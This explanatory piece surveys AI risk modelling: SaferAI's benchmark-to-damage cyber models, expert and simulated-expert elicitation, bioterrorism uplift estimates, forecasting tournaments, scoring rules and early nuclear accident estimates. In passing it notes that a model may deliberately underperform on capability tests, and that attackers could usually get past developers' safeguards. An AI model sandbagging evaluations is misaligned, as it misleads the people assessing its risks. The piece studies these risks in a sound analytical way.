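No data connect a benchmark score to the number of ransomware gangs, so every point on the curve is a judgement. The judgement is harder when the benchmark and the factor have little in common. For example, phishing depends on social engineering, the manipulation of people into giving something away, but neither benchmark tests it. Ranking the tasks by difficulty adds another error, because a model might solve the fifth-hardest task and fail an easier one.

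### Networks, fitted ranges and random draws

A Bayesian network is a diagram in which each box represents something uncertain and the arrows show which other boxes its probability depends on. In SaferAI's networks, arrows run from the benchmark score at the top to the factors below it, so choosing a higher score changes all of those factors at once.

The 2% success rate in the invented example might come from three steps: the forged letter gets into the company's records (0.5), the agent then prepares a payment (0.1), and the payment goes through (0.4). Multiplying these probabilities, as in an event tree, gives 0.02.

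Some steps have alternatives. If a criminal can get in through a deceptive email (0.3) or a software flaw (0.2), and can try both independently, the chance of getting in is 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.44. If trying one route rules out the other, Murray and colleagues use a different rule, which they call "CHOICE". They assume that every step either succeeds or fails completely. They also assume that attackers have no routes other than those in the diagram, which makes the risk look smaller.

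Next, the researchers turn each expert's answers into a curve. The expert gives a best guess and two bounds, as in the IDEA protocol, and states how likely the truth is to lie between the bounds. For probabilities, the researchers fit a beta distribution, a flexible curve that stays between 0 and 1. For quantities such as damage, they fit a related curve called PERT, whose average is

average = (a + 4m + b) / 6

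where m is the most likely value, and a and b are the ends of the curve. If the most likely damage is $1 million and the curve runs from $0.2 million to $7.8 million, the average is $2 million.

A computer then combines the curves by Monte Carlo sampling. It picks one expert at random, draws a value for each factor from that expert's curves, multiplies the values and records the result. After thousands of repetitions, the results form the distribution.

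Taking all the values in one draw from the same expert preserves some of the correlation between errors in different factors. An expert who thinks AI is very useful to criminals will probably give high estimates for every factor. If the computer combined this expert's number of attackers with a sceptic's success rate, it would produce many moderate totals that neither expert believes. But the computer still draws each factor separately from within one expert's answers, which assumes that the errors in that expert's estimates are independent.

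The result shows how unsure the experts are about average yearly damage, not how much damage may vary from year to year. If an attack succeeds once in ten years on average and costs $1 billion each time, the average damage is $100 million a year, and experts might be nearly certain of that figure. Yet about nine years in ten would pass without any loss, and in most of the others the loss would be $1 billion. An insurer would need to know the chance of a year with such a loss. Murray and colleagues recognise that decision-makers may prefer this kind of figure and recommend modelling extreme losses separately.

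### Nine experts and five simulated ones

The researchers invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. They followed the IDEA protocol for one scenario, a ransomware attack in which criminals lock a small company's files, steal copies and demand money. The scenario had ten factors, each with five levels of AI capability, so each expert was asked for 50 sets of estimates. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions, led an online discussion between the two rounds of estimates.

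The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, partly because a probability can't exceed 1 but the number of attackers has no obvious limit. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the benchmark task became harder.

Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts whose estimates were far from the group's average gave wider ranges, as they might if they knew their colleagues disagreed. The correlation averaged 0.38 but ranged from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another. One participant's estimate for a world with AI was a third of the baseline, apparently because the participant hadn't looked at the baseline. Another gave the same answer for all five tasks. Both may have had reasons, but the workload of 50 sets of estimates might also explain their answers.

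This one scenario took eight weeks and cost about $10,000. For the others, the researchers used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate experts. They gave it descriptions of five cybersecurity specialists, such as someone hired to attack companies' systems to test their defences, and asked it to estimate the factors as each of them. One human expert checked the answers for implausible values.

On the ransomware scenario, the researchers could compare the simulated experts with human ones. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never more than 15% away, but their quantities were up to 70% lower. If three quantities were each 70% too low, their product would be 37 times too low, so close agreement on the probabilities does not ensure similar estimates of total risk. The two groups' estimates of the increase in total risk differed by more than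 a factor of ten in places, with the human experts giving the higher figures.

The simulated experts also agreed with each other more than the human experts did. One model played all five roles, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. They sometimes estimated a lower risk for a harder task, although the instructions said that the imagined system could also solve all the easier tasks. In earlier tests, they agreed closely with one of two groups of human experts. None of this shows which group is closer to the truth, because nobody knows the true values.

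### Where the estimates rose and fell

The researchers calculated the damage for three situations: the baseline, the best AI of late 2025, and a hypothetical system that solves every task in two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. For late 2025, they used one model that solved 55% of Cybench and another that solved 12.5% of BountyBench. The table compares the late-2025 estimate with the baseline. OC1 stands for amateurs and OC5 for the most capable states.

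| Attacker | Attack | Estimated damage with late-2025 AI |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Phishing and fraudulent business emails | Rose the most |
| OC2 | Data theft using purchased passwords | Rose |
| OC2 | Stealing passwords to sell to other criminals | Rose |
| OC3 | Overloading a service until it fails | Rose |
| OC3 | Ransomware against a small company | Rose |
| OC3 | Ransomware against a large company | Fell |
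| OC4 | Sabotage of a small infrastructure site | Rose |
| OC4 | Sabotage of a large infrastructure site | Rose |
| OC5 | Espionage | Fell |

The increase in phishing is plausible, since language models write convincing personal emails and can gather information about the victim. But this result relies on simulated experts, who had to use benchmarks of software hacking to infer how much AI helps with deceiving people.

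The two decreases are more surprising. In their reasoning, the simulated experts wrote that AI tools could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. Murray and colleagues found a second cause. The simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, which can lower the average even if the most likely value stays the same. Suppose the baseline for damage is the PERT curve above, with a most likely value of $1 million and an average of $2 million. A simulated expert who thinks AI makes no difference might answer "$1 million, between $0.5 million and $1.5 million". The average is then $1 million, so AI appears to halve the damage in the model.

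The same effect could hide part of the increase in other scenarios. It could also work in the opposite direction for the human experts, whose ranges were wide and skewed. If an expert left the best guess unchanged but raised the upper limit, the average damage would rise.

No single factor explained the increases. To calculate each factor's share, the researchers compared the logarithms of the changes. If AI raises the number of attackers 1.5-fold and the chance of success threefold, the total rises 4.5-fold. The first factor accounts for ln 1.5 / ln 4.5, or 27%, of the increase, and the second accounts for 73%. By this measure, the number of attempts per attacker was not the main cause in any scenario. For data theft with purchased passwords, the increase came from more attacks, while the chance of success did not improve.

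Two pairs of scenarios were meant to show whether AI lets criminals take on larger victims. In the ransomware pair, the number of attackers rose for small companies but hardly changed for large ones. In the infrastructure pair, the number of attackers rose more for large sites, but successful attacks increased more at small ones.

Estimated damage was considerably higher for the imagined system than for late-2025 AI, and the range was wider in almost every scenario. The human experts' distribution for ransomware was so skewed that more than three-quarters of the draws were below the average, and the headline figure depended on a minority of very high draws. All four factors contributed about equally to the uncertainty, so better data on any one of them would not have narrowed the range much.

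Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, but they think the results can help with comparisons, such as which attacks or steps deserve attention first. Such comparisons are reasonable when the differences are large and have a clear explanation. Ranking scenarios with similar results is riskier, since a change in the width of a range can turn an increase into a decrease. The nine totals can't be added up to give the damage from all cybercrime, because they cover only part of it and they overlap. For example, the harm from stolen passwords includes ransomware attacks by the people who buy the passwords.

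The estimates also assume that criminals have unrestricted access to the AI system and that defenders don't improve. The researchers could have multiplied the estimates by the chance of getting past developers' safeguards, but they left this factor out because determined attackers could usually get past the safeguards of the time.

### When models solve the whole benchmark

A benchmark can distinguish between models only while some tasks remain unsolved. SaferAI's curve ends at the hardest task, so it gives two models that solve everything the same risk, even if one needs a skilled hacker's guidance and the other can plan and carry out an attack alone.

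This makes the mapping least informative for the strongest models, which matter most. AI has improved greatly since late 2025, so the estimates for "current" AI are out of date. The estimates for a system that solves both benchmarks may be more relevant, but they are also the most uncertain, and they are not an upper limit on what a later model could add.

High scores can also overstate a model's abilities if developers have trained it on the benchmark's tasks, and the mapping then exaggerates the risk. Murray and colleagues also note that scores can be too low, because testers may fail to bring out a model's full abilities or the model may deliberately perform badly. Since all nine risk models start from the same two scores, either problem would lower the estimate in every scenario, and the errors would not average out.

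SaferAI could replace a solved benchmark with a harder one, but experts would then have to estimate a new curve for every factor that depends on it. The organisation is working on adding other evidence, including tests in simulated computer networks, records of how AI agents behave and reports of real incidents.

### Asking about the total directly

In 2026, SaferAI looked more closely at the ransomware scenario that the human experts had estimated. Total damage depended much more on the BountyBench score than on the Cybench score, perhaps because BountyBench is harder and closer to a real attack.

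The follow-up also identified bottlenecks, the steps at which attackers most often fail. It took the logarithm of each step's probability of success and calculated that step's share of the total. In the invented example with probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4, the shares are 18%, 59% and 23%, so getting the agent to prepare the payment is the main bottleneck. In the ransomware scenario without AI, gaining administrator rights was a bigger obstacle than moving between computers. With late-2025 AI, moving between computers was the bigger obstacle. A company that trusted the estimates could use them to decide which defence to strengthen first.

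In the discussion that followed, a critic argued it would be better to describe a new AI model to the experts in detail and ask them directly how much damage it would cause. Experts who think about the total can allow for things that the four-factor product leaves out. If an attack becomes very profitable, far more criminals will attempt it. If losses grow, companies will spend more on defence, and governments may intervene. AI might also help defenders find and fix flaws in their own systems. Any of these could change the total more than a better estimate of one step would.

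SaferAI replied that experts agree more easily on narrow questions, because each expert imagines a different attack when asked a broad one. It cited research from 1988 to 1996 that favoured smaller questions, but accepted that the findings might not apply here. The critic did not think easier agreement was an advantage, because experts who agree on every step but disagree about the total must disagree about how the steps fit together. The model fixes how the steps fit together without the experts' input.

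A single total doesn't show a company which safeguard to buy, and reviewers can't check the reasoning behind it. But a detailed model is only as accurate as its structure, and this one doesn't account for criminals or defenders changing their behaviour. SaferAI would like to ask experts for both kinds of estimate and compare them, but has lacked the time and money. The comparison would be useful even if nobody knew the right answer. If the four factors gave $20 million and the same experts directly estimated $200 million, the experts would have to explain what the model was missing.

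*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, a study by the research organisation GovAI, comes closer to the direct approach. Respondents estimated the damage from worms, programs that spread from computer to computer by themselves, with and without a particular AI capability being widely available. With the capability, their median estimate of the chance of a worm attack causing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 roughly tripled, and expected yearly damage rose two- to fivefold. The $10 billion question covers the rare bad year, which SaferAI's averages don't show. However, the sample was small and the estimates were very uncertain.

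### From a biology test to expected deaths

In GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Luca Righetti uses a simpler model to convert biological capability tests into an estimate of the risk from attackers who act alone. The model draws on historical cases, expert judgement and the frequency of comparable events.

Righetti supposed that AI raised by 10 percentage points the share of science and engineering graduates who could make a virus as complex as influenza, and that it also helped them plan an attack. Under these assumptions, the yearly probability of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker rose from 0.15% to 1.0%, adding 12,000 expected deaths a year. Righetti valued these deaths at about $100 billion.

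The two probabilities differ by 0.85 percentage points, so 12,000 extra deaths a year corresponds to an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. The 12,000 figure is an average over many years, not a prediction for each year. About 99 years out of 100 would have no such epidemic, and in the remaining year there could be a catastrophe.

The baseline of 0.15% a year means one epidemic in about 670 years, and no historical record is long enough to check it. SaferAI can at least compare its baselines with crimes that happen every day. But Righetti's starting point is more directly related to the danger than a benchmark score is. An experiment with and without AI could measure a result like a rise of 10 percentage points in the share of people who can do something. The hard part is then estimating how many of the people who could carry out an attack would try.

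Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the report. Each gave a median and a range, and GovAI reports that their medians were similar to Righetti's, with high uncertainty throughout. The report already contained an estimate, so some of the agreement may come from anchoring on its figures. A second group that estimated the risk before seeing the report would be a stronger check.

### A network for phishing

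Jackson and colleagues, at the University of California, Berkeley, propose using Bayesian networks to tell when a cyber risk is approaching an unacceptable level. They sketch one for phishing, where the outcome is whether an employee opens a malicious email. The network includes attackers' factors, such as how well AI writes and how believable the message is, and defenders' factors, such as email filters.

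The sketch illustrates a structure and does not estimate yearly damage. Estimating that damage in dollars would require modeling what happens after the employee opens the email and adding the number of attacks and the cost of each success. Jackson and colleagues found plenty of published information for small trial networks, but extracting and combining it would take a lot of work.

They want to use the network to work backwards from an outcome as well as forwards. SaferAI's models run mainly in one direction, from a benchmark score to damage, and can't answer every question about how one step affects another. With a complete network, an analyst who knew that an employee had opened a malicious email could ask whether a failed filter or an unusually convincing message was the more likely cause.

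Analysts can also use new data to update the experts' estimates. Suppose an expert thinks 20% of employees would open a certain kind of email and is as confident as if they had seen 50 cases. This is equivalent to 10 opened emails out of 50. A company then tests 100 employees, and 30 open the email. Adding these results gives 40 out of 150, which raises the estimate to 27%. As the company tests more employees, the expert's first guess has less effect on the estimate.

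Jackson and colleagues prefer Bayesian networks to Monte Carlo simulation partly because simulation usually needs historical data. But lack of data is a problem for both methods, and the two can be combined, as SaferAI does by running simulations on a Bayesian network filled with experts' estimates.

Unlike SaferAI's models, the sketch includes defenders who adapt. In one experiment that Jackson and colleagues cite, 54% of people clicked the link in phishing emails from an automated AI system, compared with 12% for ordinary phishing emails. In the same study, an AI model detected 97.25% of phishing emails with no false alarms. If that detector worked equally well on the AI system's emails, employees at a company using it would click the link in only about 1.5% of those sent. If half of all companies used it, the average rate would be about 28%, still more than twice the rate for ordinary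 emails without the detector. The effect of AI on phishing therefore depends heavily on how quickly companies install better filters, which a benchmark for attackers can't measure.

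## Expert surveys and forecasting tournaments: how accurate the estimates are

SaferAI's ransomware model relied on nine experts, and nobody could check how accurate their estimates were. Larger studies have asked hundreds of people about AI risks. Some only record opinions. Others, called forecasting tournaments, ask what will happen by a set date and score the answers after that date. Tournaments have provided a lot of evidence about how well people forecast AI progress, but very little about how well they forecast catastrophes.

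### What 272 experts believe

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 AI experts from 37 countries. Each had at least two years of relevant work or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk. The survey ran three Delphi rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three. Experts rated only those of the 24 risks they knew about, and the number of raters per risk ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency in AI systems.

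For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. These are the levels for physical harm and financial loss:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 |
| Minor | Moderate to severe injuries | $10,000 to $1 million |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
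| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more |

The full scale also describes harms that are hard to count, such as damage to democracy. The experts answered once for "business as usual", in which nobody takes additional measures against AI risks, and once for a world with pragmatic, cost-effective measures. These five risks had the highest average severity under business as usual:

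| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Probability of catastrophe | Probability with pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% |

On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. With pragmatic measures, five risks stayed above 10%, and none fell below 5%. The order of the top five means little, because only 0.05 points separate them. The experts disagreed when asked to list their three greatest concerns. The most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, appeared on only 27% of the lists.

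The probabilities in the table are averages, and very different opinions can produce the same average. If ten experts average 20%, all of them may have said 20%, or eight may have said 2% and two 92%. Saeri and colleagues found that experts disagreed most about the extremes. Most expected something like "substantial" harm, but they differed sharply on the chance of catastrophe, especially for risks without historical precedent.

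Between rounds, the experts saw charts of the group's ratings and read each other's comments, along with summaries written by an AI. They could then revise their previous answers, which the survey had already filled in. Saeri and colleagues don't report how far the ratings moved, so readers can't tell from the published results whether this feedback brought the experts closer together. The data are public, so someone else could work it out.

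It is also unclear what the experts were imagining when they rated a catastrophe. The scale puts a million deaths on the same level as a loss of $100 billion, which implies $100,000 per death. The severity table in the PRA for AI framework mostly uses $10 million per death, a hundred times more. An expert who gave a 20% chance of catastrophe may have been thinking of a financial crash in which nobody dies. One participant asked whether to count all harm involving AI or only harm that wouldn't have happened without it. For a crime that existed before AI, such as fraud, the two estimates could be very different.

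Saeri and colleagues warn that people who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be more worried than other experts. They also note that each person rated risks from their own field, and that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters do. The survey is good evidence of what people who work on AI risk consider important, but a survey can't show whether 21% is a good estimate.

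### Scores from the existential risk tournament

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 89 superforecasters and 80 experts answered questions about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%.

Those forecasts have decades to run, but 38 of the tournament's 172 questions now have answers. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025), the institute reports how the participants did. On four questions about AI, they gave these average probabilities to what then happened:

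| Result that AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters by more, but overestimated it in some other technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was, and they expected machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture at least 30 times as much as they actually did.

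Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did far better than members of the public. Individually, they were no more accurate than two simple methods, assuming that nothing will change and extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but still no better than extending the trend.

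The "nothing will change" rule did well partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen. For the same reason, anyone who always predicts "no catastrophe" will have an excellent record until a catastrophe happens.

### Forecasts of AI progress since then

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did somewhat better, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. In August 2025, Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics benchmark, by the end of 2026. It had reached 94% by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize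 problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics, was about 2054. OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of them in September 2026.

Todd chose which forecasts to compare, and others look more accurate. In *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the research group Epoch AI scored predictions for the end of 2025. The median forecast for the FrontierMath benchmark was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Forecasts for most of the other benchmarks were also fairly close. The exception was Cybench, where the median was 20 percentage points too low. SaferAI uses Cybench to estimate the risk of cyberattacks, so anyone who had relied on the forecast would have expected AI models to reach the high-risk part of SaferAI's curves later than they did.

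That would be a mistake about timing. We couldn't infer from it whether the curves themselves are right, because an AI system can pass a test years early and still cause less damage than people feared, or more. Todd notes that most forecasters expected no large effects on GDP or employment by late 2026, and there haven't been any. The same forecasters could therefore have badly misjudged AI's capabilities while correctly predicting its economic effects so far.

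### Biology: better test scores, no clear gain in the laboratory

Researchers studying biological weapons have tested forecasts of what AI can do and how much it helps people. For *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts and 22 leading generalist forecasters how likely people were to cause an epidemic, deliberately or by accident, that would kill more than 100,000. The median expert estimate was 0.3% for 2028.

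The institute then asked how various AI capabilities would change this estimate. The median expert put the risk at 1.5% if AI could match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks how to fix problems in laboratory experiments. Most participants expected AI to reach this level after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had reached it by April 2025, a few months after the survey.

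The experts also thought that safeguards would greatly reduce the risk. Their median estimate was 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, but 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against misuse and the law required companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

After o3 passed the test, the institute asked a different group almost the same question, and their median was 0.3% again. So the risk isn't necessarily 1.5% now, even though the condition has been met. The two groups may have had different views, or people may find a capability more alarming when it is hypothetical than when it exists and no epidemic has followed.

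The second group was forecasting the results of a laboratory trial with 153 novices. Over eight weeks, the novices tried to grow cells, assemble DNA and produce a harmless virus, with few instructions. Half could use the internet, and the other half could use the internet and AI. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, compare the median forecasts with the share of novices who completed all three tasks:

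| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Here the forecasters made the opposite mistake and expected AI to help more than it did. The virologists, who knew the most about the work, were the furthest off, although the comparison is uncertain because there were only 17 of them. They may have forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner.

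Only nine people in the trial succeeded, four with AI and five without, so it leaves much uncertainty about AI's effect. According to *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), the success rate with AI could plausibly be anywhere from about a quarter of the rate without it to 2.6 times that rate. The median forecaster's estimate of 2.25 times is within that range, but the prediction that 27% of novices with AI would succeed was clearly too high.

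AI helped much more on written and computer-based tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to more than 17%. A person who can look up the right answer may still be unable to keep cells alive for several weeks. Neither result shows how much today's stronger models would help in a laboratory.

Of the 65 forecasters who answered again after learning the trial's results, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of an epidemic, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Before the results, the middle half of the estimates had ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold difference. Even among the 15 people who had predicted the trial best, the middle half ranged from 0.01% to about 0.7%. The results showed who had best predicted how novices would perform in a laboratory, but not whose estimate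 of the epidemic risk was right.

### Why ordinary scoring barely tests rare events

Tournaments often use the Brier score, which is the square of the difference between the forecast p and the outcome o:

Brier score = (p − o)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so a lower score is better. Suppose one forecaster gives a catastrophe a probability of 1 in 1,000 and another gives it 1 in 100,000:

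| Forecast | Score if nothing happens | Score if it happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.000001 | 0.998 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.0000000001 | 0.99998 |

If the catastrophe doesn't happen, the two forecasters' scores differ by about one millionth, although one thinks it is 100 times as likely as the other does. On an ordinary question, someone who gives 70% to an event that happens scores 0.07 better than someone who gives 60%. It would take 70,000 questions about rare events that don't happen to make up that difference.

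Even if the catastrophe happens, the scores differ by only 0.002. A logarithmic score separates the two forecasters much better in that case. When an event happens, the score is −ln(p), which gives 6.9 for the first forecaster and 11.5 for the second. But if nothing happens, the logarithmic scores differ by only about 0.001.

Checking the accuracy of forecasts about rare events requires many questions. If each event has a probability of 1 in 1,000, it takes about 3,000 independent questions to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one event, and nobody can write that many about AI catastrophes.

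The Delphi experts' estimates are easier to test because they are so high. If each of 18 risks has at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by September 2030, the expected number of risks that cause one is at least 1.8, whether or not the risks are linked. If the risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, there would be an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe. But the risks overlap. An AI-assisted biological weapon, for example, would belong under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks". Saeri and colleagues did not ask about the combined probability, and they warn against inferring a high one. Even so, the experts' estimates will look too high if no catastrophe has happened by September 2030, though if one has, people will probably argue about whether AI caused it.

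### Giving better judges more weight

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) lists the difficulty of getting well-calibrated estimates from experts as an obstacle to using Bayesian networks. One response is to test the experts first and give more weight to the estimates of those who do well. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed the best-known method for this, often called the classical model.

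The organiser mixes the real questions with about ten test questions whose answers the organiser knows, or soon will, but the experts don't. For the accounts agent, a test question might be "How many attempted invoice frauds did our bank record last year?" For each question, an expert gives a middle estimate and a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time. If an expert were perfectly calibrated, 5% of true values would fall below the range, 45% between the bottom of the range and the middle estimate, 45% between the middle estimate and the top, and 5% above the range.

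The calibration score is the probability that such an expert would do at least as badly as this one by chance. Suppose Anna's ranges contain all ten true values, with five on each side of her middle estimates. Her score is about 0.55. Ben's ranges miss five of the ten, two on one side and three on the other, and the rest are split almost evenly around his middle estimates. His score is about 0.014. Cooke multiplies this by a second score that rewards narrow ranges:

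weight = calibration score × information score

Narrow ranges can't compensate for being wrong half the time. Even if Ben's information score is twice Anna's, she gets about 95% of the combined weight. Many studies also set a minimum calibration score, which could exclude Ben altogether.

In 2017, Abigail Colson and Cooke examined 33 studies that had weighted experts by their performance on test questions. On those same questions, the weighted answers did better than a simple average in 32 studies. That comparison favors weighting, because it scores the answers on the questions used to set the weights. When Colson and Cooke set the weights on some test questions and scored the results on others, weighting still did better in 26 studies. Its ranges were about half as wide as those from the simple average, by their measure of information, but slightly less well calibrated.

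This is good evidence that the method works for questions like the test questions. But test questions need answers that someone can measure, and there aren't ten past AI catastrophes to ask about. An expert who knows how many invoice frauds a bank sees in a year has shown useful knowledge of fraud, but it's much less clear that they know how likely forty companies' agents are to fail in the same week.

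### Can training improve estimates?

People can learn to be better calibrated. In experiments published in 1980, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff asked people for hundreds of probabilities and then showed them how often they had been right at each level of confidence. Most of the improvement came after the first round of feedback. The skill carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others.

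Training has also improved accuracy in forecasting tournaments. In the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of people to forecast world events, a short course in probability improved Brier scores by 6 to 11% compared with no training. The course taught people to start from how often similar events had happened and then adjust for the case at hand. An assessor can do this for invoice fraud, but when a harm has no precedent, the choice of what counts as similar may matter more than any later adjustment. One person might start from past computer worms and another from industrial accidents.

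Both kinds of training also rely on frequent feedback, and people who estimate rare events almost never get any.

### Asking for very small probabilities

The wording of a question can change an answer more than expertise does. In a public survey connected with the existential risk tournament, people's estimates of extinction risk were several orders of magnitude lower when they answered in odds, such as "1 in a million", than when they answered in percentages. Someone answering in percentages may treat 1% as the smallest sensible number. The tournament's participants had more practice with probabilities, so the effect on them was probably smaller, but nobody knows by how much.

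The format of an estimate also affects how risky it seems to readers. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) reports that "5%" generally seems less risky than "1 in 20", which seems less risky than "5 in 100". For probabilities below 1%, it suggests using frequencies with the same denominator throughout. Readers can compare "3 in 100,000" with "200 in 100,000" more easily than "1 in 33,333" with "1 in 500".

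Frequencies don't always help experts produce an estimate, though. *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (2013) describes building a medical model of oesophageal cancer, which is rare in the Netherlands. Specialists who were asked to picture a hundred patients with particular characteristics found this very difficult or impossible. Choosing between lotteries, another standard technique, forced them to imagine rare or unethical situations and took too long. When they marked several probabilities on one line, they tended to space the marks to look neat.

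These doctors had at least treated patients with the disease. An assessor who is asked to imagine 100,000 companies with the same accounts agent, and to estimate how many would lose everything this year, has less experience to draw on.

Assessors can also compare the new risk with small risks whose frequency is known. The company could ask whether an emptied bank account is more or less likely this year than a serious fire at its offices. If insurers' records show that the yearly chance of such a fire is 1 in 2,000, the answer gives a rough upper or lower limit for the theft. This can expose careless numbers, because an assessor who had written 1 in 100 for the theft might realise that they consider it less likely than the fire. But the comparison can also pull estimates towards whichever risk the organiser chose, and people can be confident in a comparison that is wrong. The institute says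 its continuing research includes better methods for low-probability forecasts.

### From test questions to unprecedented events

Accuracy on the tournament's 38 short-term questions had almost no correlation with participants' estimates of any long-term risk. So even if good short-term forecasters were also better judges of distant catastrophes, the results wouldn't show which view of AI risk to adopt, because the most accurate participants didn't share one.

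Long discussion hasn't settled the matter either. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people with opposing views on AI. The worried group, all experts, gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100. The sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. Together they looked for questions, answerable by 2030, whose answers would do most to change their minds. This is a sensible way to look for evidence before a catastrophe, but the answers would only be evidence about the reasons behind each view and wouldn't directly test either probability.

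The accuracy of a forecast may depend as much on the form of the question as on its subject. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasting systems now equal or beat the best people on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election. About a year earlier, the institute had found AI systems significantly worse at conditional questions, such as what will happen to the stock market if a particular party wins. Risk models consist largely of conditional questions, such as whether the employee will approve a false payment if the agent prepares one.

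Uplift, the change that AI itself causes, is harder still to estimate. Companies that use AI agents for their accounts might suffer more fraud simply because they handle more money. An estimate of fraud at companies that use agents would include that difference, but a company wants to know how much fraud the agent itself would add. Researchers at the institute are studying such questions with Freeciv, a strategy game in which they can reload a saved position, change one thing and see how the outcome differs. Nobody can replay the real world this way, so doing well at the game would not be enough to show that a forecaster can estimate uplift outside it.

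The record so far doesn't justify trusting any one group on every question. Experts predicted AI benchmark results more accurately than superforecasters did, but superforecasters were better than virologists at predicting how novices would perform in a laboratory. For the accounts agent, it would make sense to test people on questions as close as possible to each step of the scenario. Before the next security test, the company could ask its experts how many of 200 hidden instructions the agent will obey, then give more weight on that step to those who come closest. It would need a different test to find out who can estimate how many criminals will attempt an attack.

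## What nuclear power and spaceflight show about predicted accident rates

Forecasting tournaments would need more than a few years to score estimates of how likely rare disasters are. Nuclear engineers and NASA began publishing such estimates decades ago, and some of the disasters have since happened.

### Estimates made before Three Mile Island

In 1957, the American Atomic Energy Commission put the chance of a catastrophic reactor accident at about one in a million per reactor-year (one reactor running for one year). According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, the Commission relied on a poll of experts and admitted that nobody would ever know the exact figure. In 1966, General Electric calculated the same number by assuming that each of a reactor's three main subsystems would fail once in a hundred years and multiplying the three probabilities.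 *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents* (Raju, 2014) gives this as an early example of the method. The multiplication is correct only if no single cause can disable more than one subsystem.

The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) was far more thorough. Norman Rasmussen of MIT led about 60 people, who spent three years examining the two types of water-cooled reactor then in use in the United States. These reactors had run for about 200 reactor-years without a core melting, so the team built its estimate from chains of smaller failures. It estimated that a core would melt about once in 20,000 reactor-years, and put the uncertainty in its accident probabilities at a factor of 5 in either direction.

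A review group under the physicist Harold Lewis praised the Reactor Safety Study's method but called some of its calculations "indefensible". Lewis said in *Nuclear Reactors*, a broadcast interview on The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, that the group could not tell whether the study had overstated or understated the risk, but was sure it had greatly understated the uncertainty. Researchers for the electricity industry disagreed, arguing in *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study* that the study's figures were at most four times too optimistic and more likely pessimistic.

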